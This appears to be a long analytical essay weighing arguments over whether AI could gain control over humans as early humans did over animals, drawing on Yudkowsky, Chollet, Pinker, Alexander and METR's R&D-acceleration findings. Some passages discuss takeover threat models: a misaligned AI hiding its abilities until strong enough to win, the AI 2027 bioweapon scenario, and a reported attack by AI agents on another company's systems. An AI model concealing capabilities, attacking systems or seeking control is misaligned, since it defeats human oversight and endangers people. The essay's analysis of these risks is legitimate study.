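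But humans and chimpanzees also had to learn from observation and experiment. Early humans in Africa could watch much the same plants, animals and fires as chimpanzees could, and they learned far more from them. The need for experience therefore can't prevent a large difference in control. Yudkowsky objects that people move from "some experience is necessary" to "a lot of experience is necessary". He grants that an AI would need practice before it could control the body of an octopus, but he doesn't see why that matters if the practice takes three days.

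The amount of experience needed depends partly on who chooses the experiments. Suppose exactly one of a million compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. A chemist who tests them one at a time will need about 500,000 weeks on average, or 9,600 years. Another chemist tests a mixture of half the compounds. The result rules out half a million at once, and she keeps halving those that remain. She needs 20 weeks, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one.

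She can do better by numbering the compounds in binary, with 20 digits each, and preparing 20 mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second every compound with a 1 as its second digit, and so on. She tests them all in the same week and reads the number of the right compound from the results. Real compounds interfere with each other in mixtures, so chemists can't usually be this efficient. Intelligence can replace a great many experiments, but even a perfect chemist could not guarantee an answer from fewer than 20 yes-or-no results or in less than a week.

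Yudkowsky makes a rough guess about how much faster thinking would help in AI research. If researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but could do no new physics or biology experiments, he would expect progress to be perhaps 50 times as fast. Making their computers 1,000 times as fast instead would speed things up by at most 5 times. These are guesses, but a standard formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows what they assume. If w is the share of the time that faster thinking can't shorten, and the rest of the work goes s times as fast, then

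speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Share of time that faster thinking can't shorten | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times as fast |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 2% | 48 |
| None | 1,000 |

A 50-fold speed-up is possible only if researchers spend no more than about 2 per cent of their time on things faster thinking can't shorten. That may be true of mathematics, but it is certainly false of testing whether a drug prevents dementia. So the claim that thinking faster gains little is true in some fields and badly wrong in others. The weaker argument passes the test and implies a limit on speed. If half the work is waiting, no amount of intelligence will make it more than twice as fast unless somebody finds a quicker kind of experiment.

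### Whether any mind can be good at everything

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, thinks people have greatly exaggerated the risk from superintelligent AI. He endorses five objections by the technology writer Kevin Kelly:

1. Intelligence isn't a single scale, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AI systems won't either.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other media.
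4. The dimensions of intelligence aren't infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Hoel traces these objections to what he calls an "evolutionary" view, in which every intelligence is adapted to its own small set of problems. One AI flies a plane and another filters spam, and neither could do the other's job. He contrasts this with a "deistic" view, in which intelligence is a single scale that runs from a rock, through mice and Einstein, to something close to God.

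*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, objects that without some way of comparing minds we couldn't call a human smarter than a squirrel. A squirrel may well be better than most people at remembering where it buried hundreds of nuts. But people decide whether to cut down the woods it lives in, and the effect on the squirrel is the same whether we call people's advantage intelligence or a different style of thinking. The lack of a single scale of intelligence did not stop humans from gaining control over squirrels, so it can't by itself stop AI from gaining control over humans.

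Hoel does discuss one way of putting all minds on a single scale, a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They add up how well an agent does on every possible problem and give simpler problems more weight:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) · V

V is the agent's score on a problem, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the problem. Adding 10 bits to K cuts a problem's weight to about a thousandth. Hoel points out that even Einstein would score rather low, because people are bad at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels on a television screen that are the same colour. The reply is that only problems relevant to changing the world matter here. An AI that was very bad at comparing pixels but much better than us at engineering and persuasion would still be dangerous.

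Hoel then appeals to David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats every other across all possible problems. For example, suppose a coin has come up heads twice and somebody has to predict the third flip. If all sequences of three flips are equally likely, heads-heads-heads is as likely as heads-heads-tails, so every method of prediction is right half the time.

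Chollet had used the same theorem against general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the real world isn't like this, because it is full of patterns. He compares several ways of predicting flips, including Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a chance of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The table applies his comparison to 200 flips that come up in exactly the expected proportions:

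| Coin | Someone who always says 73% heads | Laplace's rule after 200 flips | A person who looks for patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads 73% of the time | Exactly right | 72.8% | About the same as Laplace |
| Heads 7% of the time | Badly wrong | 7.4% | About the same as Laplace |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Wrong | 33.7% | Right about nearly every flip |
| Fair | Wrong | 50% | 50% |

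The person does almost as well as the specialist on the specialist's own coin, and much better on the others. The theorem is still true, because the person would do worse on sequences with no pattern or with misleading ones, but such sequences aren't common in the world we live in. For the same reason, humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although neither evolved to do it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out broad ability in practice.

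Kelly's weaker claim is that a mind with many skills, like a Swiss Army knife, will be worse at each of them than a specialist. This is often true when both have the same resources, but it gives people little protection against a machine with more resources than they have. An Olympic decathlete would lose the javelin to an Olympic javelin thrower but beat nearly everyone else in all ten events.

Hoel also thinks that improving one mental ability usually weakens others. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and many of the brain's limits are biological. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and much smaller neurons would fire at random. Silicon has limits too, but there is no reason to expect them to be at the same level. Kelly asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum level of intelligence. The same question could have been asked about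 *Homo erectus*, who made the same hand axe for a million years but were not at the maximum. We may be nearer the limit than they were, but Kelly gives no evidence that we are.

Uneven abilities could still slow AI down. Suppose a machine must surpass people at programming, persuasion and running factories before it can take over, and it does so in years 1, 3 and 14 respectively. A forecast based on its programming alone would put the takeover 13 years too early. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* concedes that growth may not be exponential and that the physical world is slow. It argues that AI would still be dangerous, because steady improvement could outpace human understanding, and a system with the wrong aims might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win.

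### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, combines several of these objections. He starts by arguing that intelligence depends on the body, upbringing, culture and problems that a mind develops with. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human company never learn to speak properly. He concludes that an improved brain would achieve little unless its surroundings improved as well.

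Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees and mice also depend on their surroundings, yet humans became much smarter than either. The clearest example is Gua, a chimpanzee who never learned to talk although the Kelloggs raised her alongside their son. Brains do need a suitable setting, as Chollet says and as the Polar Inuit found when they lost their kayaks, but he is wrong if he means that better brains in the same setting would gain little.

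Chollet also makes an argument about early humans. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, he writes, would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Such a person could use only a little of their ability, and he sees no sign that people today have more opportunities than they have the ability to use. (The vocabulary is probably too small. Thomas Bridges's nineteenth-century dictionary of Yahgan, a language spoken by foragers in Tierra del Fuego, has around 32,000 entries.)

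Yudkowsky asks whether, if people have always used every opportunity their surroundings gave them, we should expect no new technology in the next 100 years. Chollet could answer that each invention creates opportunities for the next, which would explain the long delay before farming and cities quite well. But then a more intelligent agent might go through the same sequence faster, so the disagreement is about speed.

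His next argument is that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world or solve problems that everybody thought impossible. Yudkowsky thinks people are too alike for this to show what a much greater intelligence could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour any one of the genes strongly. Complicated abilities therefore become common only when nearly everybody has the genes they need, and even Einstein's brain had much the same parts as other people's.

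The chimpanzee comparison is a counterexample to the general rule that the best members of one species set the limit for every other kind of mind, but it doesn't establish that AI will go far beyond the best humans. Yudkowsky's evidence for that is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed every human Go player in three days. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the physical world.

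Finally, Chollet argues that progress is linear even though civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years. He says physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. His explanation is that as a system grows, its parts have more trouble communicating, and whatever improves slowest holds back the rest. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames bureaucracy and gives no argument for that. He denies that progress has been linear over the last 10,000 years, and the long record of population and output supports him. He also objects that the point about communication would seem to prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees, whose brains have fewer parts to coordinate.

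Bottlenecks can last for a very long time without being permanent. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who had studied only chimpanzees might have said that no ape population could grow faster than the forest's food supply. Humans eventually overcame this limit by growing their own food, though it took them most of their history.

Linear progress can also be fast. If scientists make one unit of progress a year and machines make 50, both progress linearly, but the machines do a century of the scientists' work in two years. Chollet would need to show that machines can't make the line steeper, not just that it doesn't curve upwards.

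Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely makes anyone influential, and mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent most of his adult life in minor office jobs. Barak expects some algorithm to reach an IQ of 300 soon but doesn't think this will matter much. However, he disagrees with Chollet that progress is linear, because scientists keep using one advance to make others. For example, physicists helped build computers and now use them to do physics.

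Barak notes that *Homo sapiens* has made significant progress in the 200,000 years he gives the species. He infers that a simulated population of average people could speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and ran faster. At 1,000 times the speed, 200,000 years of progress would take 200 years. It would take much less if the population started with what we know now, though it would still have to wait for real experiments. His argument passes the test because it allows a population to achieve what its cleverest members can't. Barak thinks people may well build a technology that destroys them, but he compares treating algorithms as a new species to praying to the weather. He would rather have researchers check that software stays within set limits.

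### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander have argued over many of the same points. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, such as the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips. Alexander replied with his own open letter, which addresses Pinker's four arguments in order.

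In his first argument, Pinker objects that the doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, extrapolated from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally omniscience. He also argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Pinker had made the first part of this argument in more detail years earlier, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* quotes the passage. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general factor called g. But he compares g to an overall rating for cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but engineers can't use that correlation to learn how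 to build a supercar.

Alexander gives several answers:

- GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. Progress will level off eventually, but he sees no reason why it should do so just below human level.
- In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures as not being able to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do it easily.
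- Researchers have found something like g in rats, primates and birds. In AI systems, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in test scores.
- AI systems are currently better than people at some things and worse at others, but if they keep improving, they should eventually be better even at their weakest skills.

Evidence from AI systems is a good reply to the comparison with cars. If improving one skill usually made another worse, newer models would be better at some things and worse at others, but their skills have mostly improved together. That may be because developers used more data and computing power for all of these skills, so the shared improvement doesn't show how much further the same approach will go.

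Alexander also cites *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. It "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human by arguing that size isn't a single quantity. A snake is long but thin, and a bubble has a large surface but very little in it. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person. Alexander introduces the paper as a parody of Pinker's exact argument. He doesn't call it a case of proving too much, but it works the same way, by keeping the reasoning and replacing intelligence with size. Neither Pinker's argument nor the parody mentions early humans.

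The parody rebuts the claim that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. The cruise ship may also be a misleading comparison, because it is longer, wider and heavier than any person, while present AI systems are more like the snake. The parody doesn't address the second part of Pinker's argument, about observation and experiment.

Early humans provide evidence on whether having to experiment prevents intelligence from giving control, and some of the best comes from Pinker himself. The armadillo hunters in *The cognitive niche* could not have found the animal by reasoning alone. They had to test their ideas with smoke and a knotted vine, which took hours, whereas the armadillos could respond only by evolving. Having to experiment limited the hunters but did not save the armadillos, so in Pinker's own account it isn't enough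 to prevent control. It might still slow an AI down a great deal, depending on how long its experiments take.

The same test applies to Alexander's trend argument. The men's record for the 100 metres fell from 10.6 seconds in 1912 to 9.58 in 2009. If it kept falling at that rate, a man would outrun the fastest cheetah some time in the 2350s. Nobody believes this, because human legs have limits that physiologists understand fairly well. Alexander would presumably reply that developers can redesign AI systems, whereas nobody has redesigned legs. That difference is relevant and a good reason to expect further gains, but a trend alone can't show how far they will go. Whether GPT-9 would gain control is a separate question, even if it turns out to be more intelligent than any human.

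Pinker's letter also argues that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report based on The Decoder's coverage. He is right that the two are different. But if hunters caused the extinction of most of the largest land animals, they presumably did it for meat, not to dominate mammoths. If agents without a desire to dominate did no such harm, as a strong version of the argument holds, the mammoths would have been safe. The weaker version is sound, since it leaves open what a machine's aims will be and treats them as something engineers can work on. According to the same report, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

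Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write. In that ending, an AI spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. To show that the forecast is more than a thought experiment, Pinker cites Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which are between one in five and one in three.

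The need for time and materials is a serious objection to the three-month timeline. Suppose the AI starts with 10,000 square kilometres of factories and solar panels and has to reach 10 million. That thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the AI would have to double everything it had built every nine days. If a factory needed a year to build its equal, the same expansion would take ten years, and people would have much longer to notice and respond. But the biological weapons don't depend on this expansion, so slower construction wouldn't necessarily delay the attack.

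## Deciding what carries over from early humans to AI systems

Early humans had to wait for knowledge to build up, and for a steadier climate in the case of farming, before they gained much control over the world. AI systems will face a similar delay only if they have to wait for similar things. The table compares early *Homo sapiens* with the AI systems that companies were running in late 2026.

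| Condition | Early humans | AI systems | Does the human delay carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulated knowledge | What relatives and neighbours could teach | A large share of everything people have published | Mostly not |
| Cooperating minds | Small bands with some contact between them | As many copies as the available chips can run | Mostly not |
| Fidelity of copying | Poor, so skills could disappear | Exact for a finished model | No |
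| Speed of learning | About 20 years for each new adult | Months for each new model, and no extra time for each copy | Only where examples are few or experiments slow |
| Means of acting on the world | Hands, fire and tools of stone, wood and bone | Computers and people, with power and chips that people supply | Yes, and AI depends more on others |
| Opponents | Animals, and other humans with similar tools | People who hold nearly all the resources and have AI of their own | AI starts in a weaker position |

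### Knowledge, copies and speed

Early humans and AI systems differ most in the accumulated knowledge they start with. A person born 100,000 years ago could learn only what the people around her knew. Developers train language models on so much published writing that a new model starts with descriptions of kayaks, bows and steam engines. But people don't write everything down. If they often copy useful steps without knowing which ones matter, as Boyd and colleagues argue, their written instructions will leave some of those steps out. A model trained only on the diaries of Burke and Wills, for example, would lack the steps that make nardoo safe to eat.

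Copying also lets AI avoid the small populations of prehistory, because a developer can start another copy of a model whenever there are spare chips to run it. Copies are less useful than the same number of different people, though. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and 20 copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20). If the copies all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10 per cent. In Henrich's model, too, a larger group has a better expert only because its members differ. Ramez Naam argues that swarms of AI agents achieve less than many people believe, according to Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion.

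A computer copies a finished model exactly, so the model's skills can't fade as Tasmanian bone-working did, as long as somebody keeps the file. But what one copy learns on the job, such as how a particular factory's pumps behave, reaches the others only if somebody passes on the record. Exact copying also preserves faults and rules out lucky mistakes like the ones that turned Jens Reimer's rudder into a keel. Developers have to get variety in other ways, for example by training models differently.

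Children take about 20 years to become competent adults, and each one has to start from scratch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Once a model is trained, every copy has its abilities immediately. But models need far more examples than people do. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, roughly 100,000 times as much. This hardly matters for writing computer programs, because examples are plentiful, but it matters a great deal when the problem is a new disease or a machine that nobody has built before.

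### Power, chips and opponents

Early humans could make their own tools, but AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity. Although hunters needed mammoths for meat, they could replace a lost spear or light a fire without them. No AI system can replace its own chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced ones, and most of those chips come from factories in Taiwan. People also run the power stations, so an AI that harmed them now would soon lose its electricity.

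Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the simple rule that more capable AI means greater danger. For an AI acting on its own, they say the danger also depends on conditions such as access to outside systems, the ability to keep running and weak safeguards. They offer a way to organise the question but don't estimate probabilities. They also point out that people can come to depend on AI. If hospitals, banks and governments hand over more and more decisions to it, people may gradually lose the ability to take those decisions back, even without an attack or disaster. Switching the AI off could then seriously harm people.

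AI systems compare worst with early humans in the opponents they would face. An armadillo could do little about a new hunting method, whereas people can change a password the same day, pass a law within a year and use other AI systems to look for attacks. People also decide what to train a model for. Carlsmith considers this the most important difference between our position and that of chimpanzees.

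However, people don't act as one side. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down. At about that time, Anthropic was developing AI roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an outside assessment described in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Aztecs' neighbours helped Cortés for their own reasons, and competing companies may likewise give AI systems more access than any of them would choose if they could decide together.

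### Whether large models are agents or tools for sharing culture

The table treats AI systems as a new kind of mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that this is a basic mistake. They put large models in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that other people have gathered.

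Their best comparison is with a market price. If a mine closes, the price of copper rises, and a builder on another continent uses less copper without hearing about the mine. The price compresses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number and loses most of the detail. A large model similarly compresses an enormous amount of human writing, and can also rearrange it, for example by turning an ornate argument into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants, and from the tens of thousands of people companies pay to rate the answers.

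Farrell and colleagues contrast this with agents such as humans and other animals, which act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and come up with new goals. In their view, large models did none of these things, and making the models bigger would not change that.

If Farrell and colleagues are right that large models are cultural technologies, the chimpanzee comparison doesn't apply to them, because it compares two kinds of agents. A large model would be part of the culture that made human brains so powerful, like the soapstone lamp and the printing press. It could still change who holds power. Farrell and colleagues think the spread of print played an important part in the French Revolution, and they say that calling large models cultural technologies increases their potential impact.

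The obvious objection is that companies now use these models to carry out tasks, which market prices don't do. They connect a model to a computer, give it a task and let it work for hours, choosing its next step, checking what happened and changing its plan. In July 2026, a group of cooperating AI agents from OpenAI attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident appears in *Featured Research*, a list of work by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR).

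Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having the abilities of an agent, but that all such systems were still very far from it. The second claim is now outdated, at least for software. Their argument about where a model's knowledge comes from holds up better, since an agent built on a large model still learned most of what it knows from human writing.

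Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of dependence. Building on Henrich's idea that the unit of human intelligence is a "collective brain" rather than a single mind, he argues that general intelligence needs institutions to coordinate people and ways to pass on knowledge, so bigger models alone would never be enough. But an AI system can use the knowledge and institutions that people have already built, much as a newborn child does. Bakshi concedes that humans are the only general intelligence we can study, which makes it hard to separate what any general intelligence must need from what humans happen to need.

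### Whether thinking turns into results

Sir John Franklin's men starved with a large library on board. Written knowledge is little use to people who can't act on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial of how far AI helps such people use it. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. Half could use language models and the internet, and the others had only the internet.

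| | With language models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Almost nobody in either group finished the whole series. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, but chance could explain the differences. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may have helped a good deal or done slight harm. They didn't turn most beginners into competent experimenters. But the participants used models from mid-2025, so we can't infer from this result how well people would do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

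Software needs no physical experiments, but much of the extra work can still fail to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads showed no matching increase, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Amdahl's law shows how this can happen. If coding was about 36 per cent of the work of releasing a program, making it 2.8 times as fast would make releases only 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the work is deciding what to build, checking it and fixing what breaks.

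Some of the new code is also not good enough. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that the people who run software projects would reject roughly half of the changes by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests. The missing downloads have a different cause, perhaps that people have limited time to try new programs. Demand for its software might not matter to an AI system seeking control, so the gap between code and downloads is better evidence about economic growth than about takeover.

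An AI system without hands can still get people to act for it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is some of the best evidence that cognitive ability can become practical influence, because people gave up something they valued. But a small donation costs the giver little, and nobody is trying to stop it. A general who controls an army would probably be harder to persuade, because generals have more to lose and colleagues who will ask questions.

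Mathematics is the most favourable case for AI, because a proof needs no laboratory and no customers. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, already counts a Millennium Prize problem as solved in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of these problems, requires publication, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before awarding the prize.

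In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The remaining proofs are unverified, and OpenAI accepts that they may contain errors. If even a modest share hold up, Farrell and colleagues were wrong to expect large models to do worst in situations unlike anything in their training data, but correct proofs alone wouldn't produce more chips.

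### Whether AI improvement feeds on itself

AI that helps with research won't cause Good's intelligence explosion unless the help grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this in a July 2026 METR note and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

Suppose each new AI model improves on the last by the same percentage and makes research 50 per cent faster, and that the first improvement takes 10 months. If each improvement needs 20 per cent more work than the one before, the next two take 8 and 6.4 months. If each needs 80 per cent more, they take 12 and 14.4 months. Progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second, even though AI speeds up research equally in both. In the growth equation, this difference corresponds to whether k is above or below 1.

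Naam argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion was not close, for reasons summarised by Noahpinion. OpenAI's own data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in ability should also bring a smaller gain in speed, so faster progress would take exponentially more money and computing power. And he saw no sign yet that progress had sped up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think it has, but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the one before. They fitted an economic model to self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

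Patel takes the opposite view because he thinks AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics that AI is now very good at. Researchers can check many of the answers automatically, so they can give a model thousands of rounds of practice. He also estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. That is about right if it works 10 times as fast and for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, which would give 42 times as much work. But faster thinking would not shorten an experiment that requires training a large model for a month.

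Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research AI does. It reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude led the easy projects, it might have saved very little time.

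Outsiders then got a much closer look. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published the results as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the conclusions at length (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement):

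- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.
- Test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress in one.
- Faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.
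- METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work and isn't confident about this.

METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have made Anthropic about 1.2 times as fast as before. The staff mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon matter more.

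This is the strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up its own development. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration. But readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research, but thought it hard to say by how much.

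### Why the findings differ

People disagree partly because they measure different things. METR (2026) ran experiments in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Other researchers asked workers how much AI had helped them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) compares METR's estimate with an earlier one from Anthropic.

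| What people measured | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time developers took on tasks with early-2025 AI | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | METR |
| Time some of the same developers took in a later study | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) | METR |
| Time newly recruited developers took in the later study | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) | METR |
| Value of their own work, as 349 technical workers judged it | 1.4 to 2 times as much | METR |
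| Their own productivity, as Anthropic staff judged it | About 12 times as much | The Indian Express |
| Output of Anthropic's researchers, estimated from code | More than 2 times as much | Kwa |
| Growth in scores, in the document released with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times as fast | Infobae |
| Growth in scores, with newer unreleased models included | 1.9 times as fast | Infobae |

The experiments with developers are weaker evidence against a large speed-up than they appear, because they may miss the people who gain most. METR warns that the benefit could be much higher among the developers and tasks that dropped out of the later study. Developers who can't bear to work without AI are unlikely to join an experiment that sometimes forbids it. The first experiment also tested AI tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than later ones.

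Self-reports probably err in the other direction. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and wording, and because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. The figure of 12 comes from quick polls on the company's messaging system, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, the company's AI development would speed up by much less than 12 times. By Amdahl's law, if 45 per cent of the time in a research project goes on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a training run, doing the rest 12 times as fast only about doubles the overall speed.

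Kwa's estimate depends on how useful the extra code is. In a standard economic formula where coding contributes a third of a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output is multiplied by about 1.6. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

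The choice of models matters too. Naam wrote before METR's report and relied on data published by companies, whereas METR could include models that nobody outside Anthropic had used. Adding the newest of these raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. These models also affect how to read Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR got 1.97 from a figure in the private version. Nobody can measure the speedup precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR objected that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed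 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Researchers also disagree about causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Such a new method could speed up progress for a while even if people did all the research. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and notes that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. METR's estimate also relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest.

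Garicano and Imas could be right about costs even if METR is right about speed. If a company's models improve twice as fast while it spends four times as much on research, each unit of progress costs twice as much. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the faster progress, but a company can also spend more on staff and on running AI assistants.

None of these measurements proves an explosion, since a company that doubles its pace only once is still making steady progress, just at a faster rate. A second doubling, with little growth in staff or computing power, would be much better evidence. If instead Anthropic's models became far more capable while its pace stayed at about twice the old one, Naam's view of diminishing returns would look right.

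### Whether AI needs an explosion to matter

In his November essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith says people argue too much about an intelligence explosion. He points out that AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians in three years, and nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present steady rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He also doubts that the effects of steady progress would be gradual, because new technologies often do little until they are good enough to be worth buying, and then change a whole industry quickly, as electricity did in factories.

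Smith adds that people could do little about an explosion anyway. If it begins once AI reaches a certain level, halving the rate of progress would only postpone it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He doesn't believe governments could stop progress completely, and he expects research on making AI safe to fall behind as soon as an explosion starts.

Smith's argument about delay is weaker than his argument about steady progress. Any extra years would come before the explosion, when safety researchers could still keep up, and five years is a long time in a field where models still struggled with arithmetic in 2023. Those years might not be enough, but Smith gives no reason to think they wouldn't help.

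Prehistory supports him on the main point. If hunters caused the extinction of the largest land animals, they did it without an explosion in intelligence or technology. Each generation of hunters had much the same brains and nearly the same spears as its parents. An explosion would change how much time people have to notice and respond. The animals had centuries or more, but no way of finding out what was happening to them.
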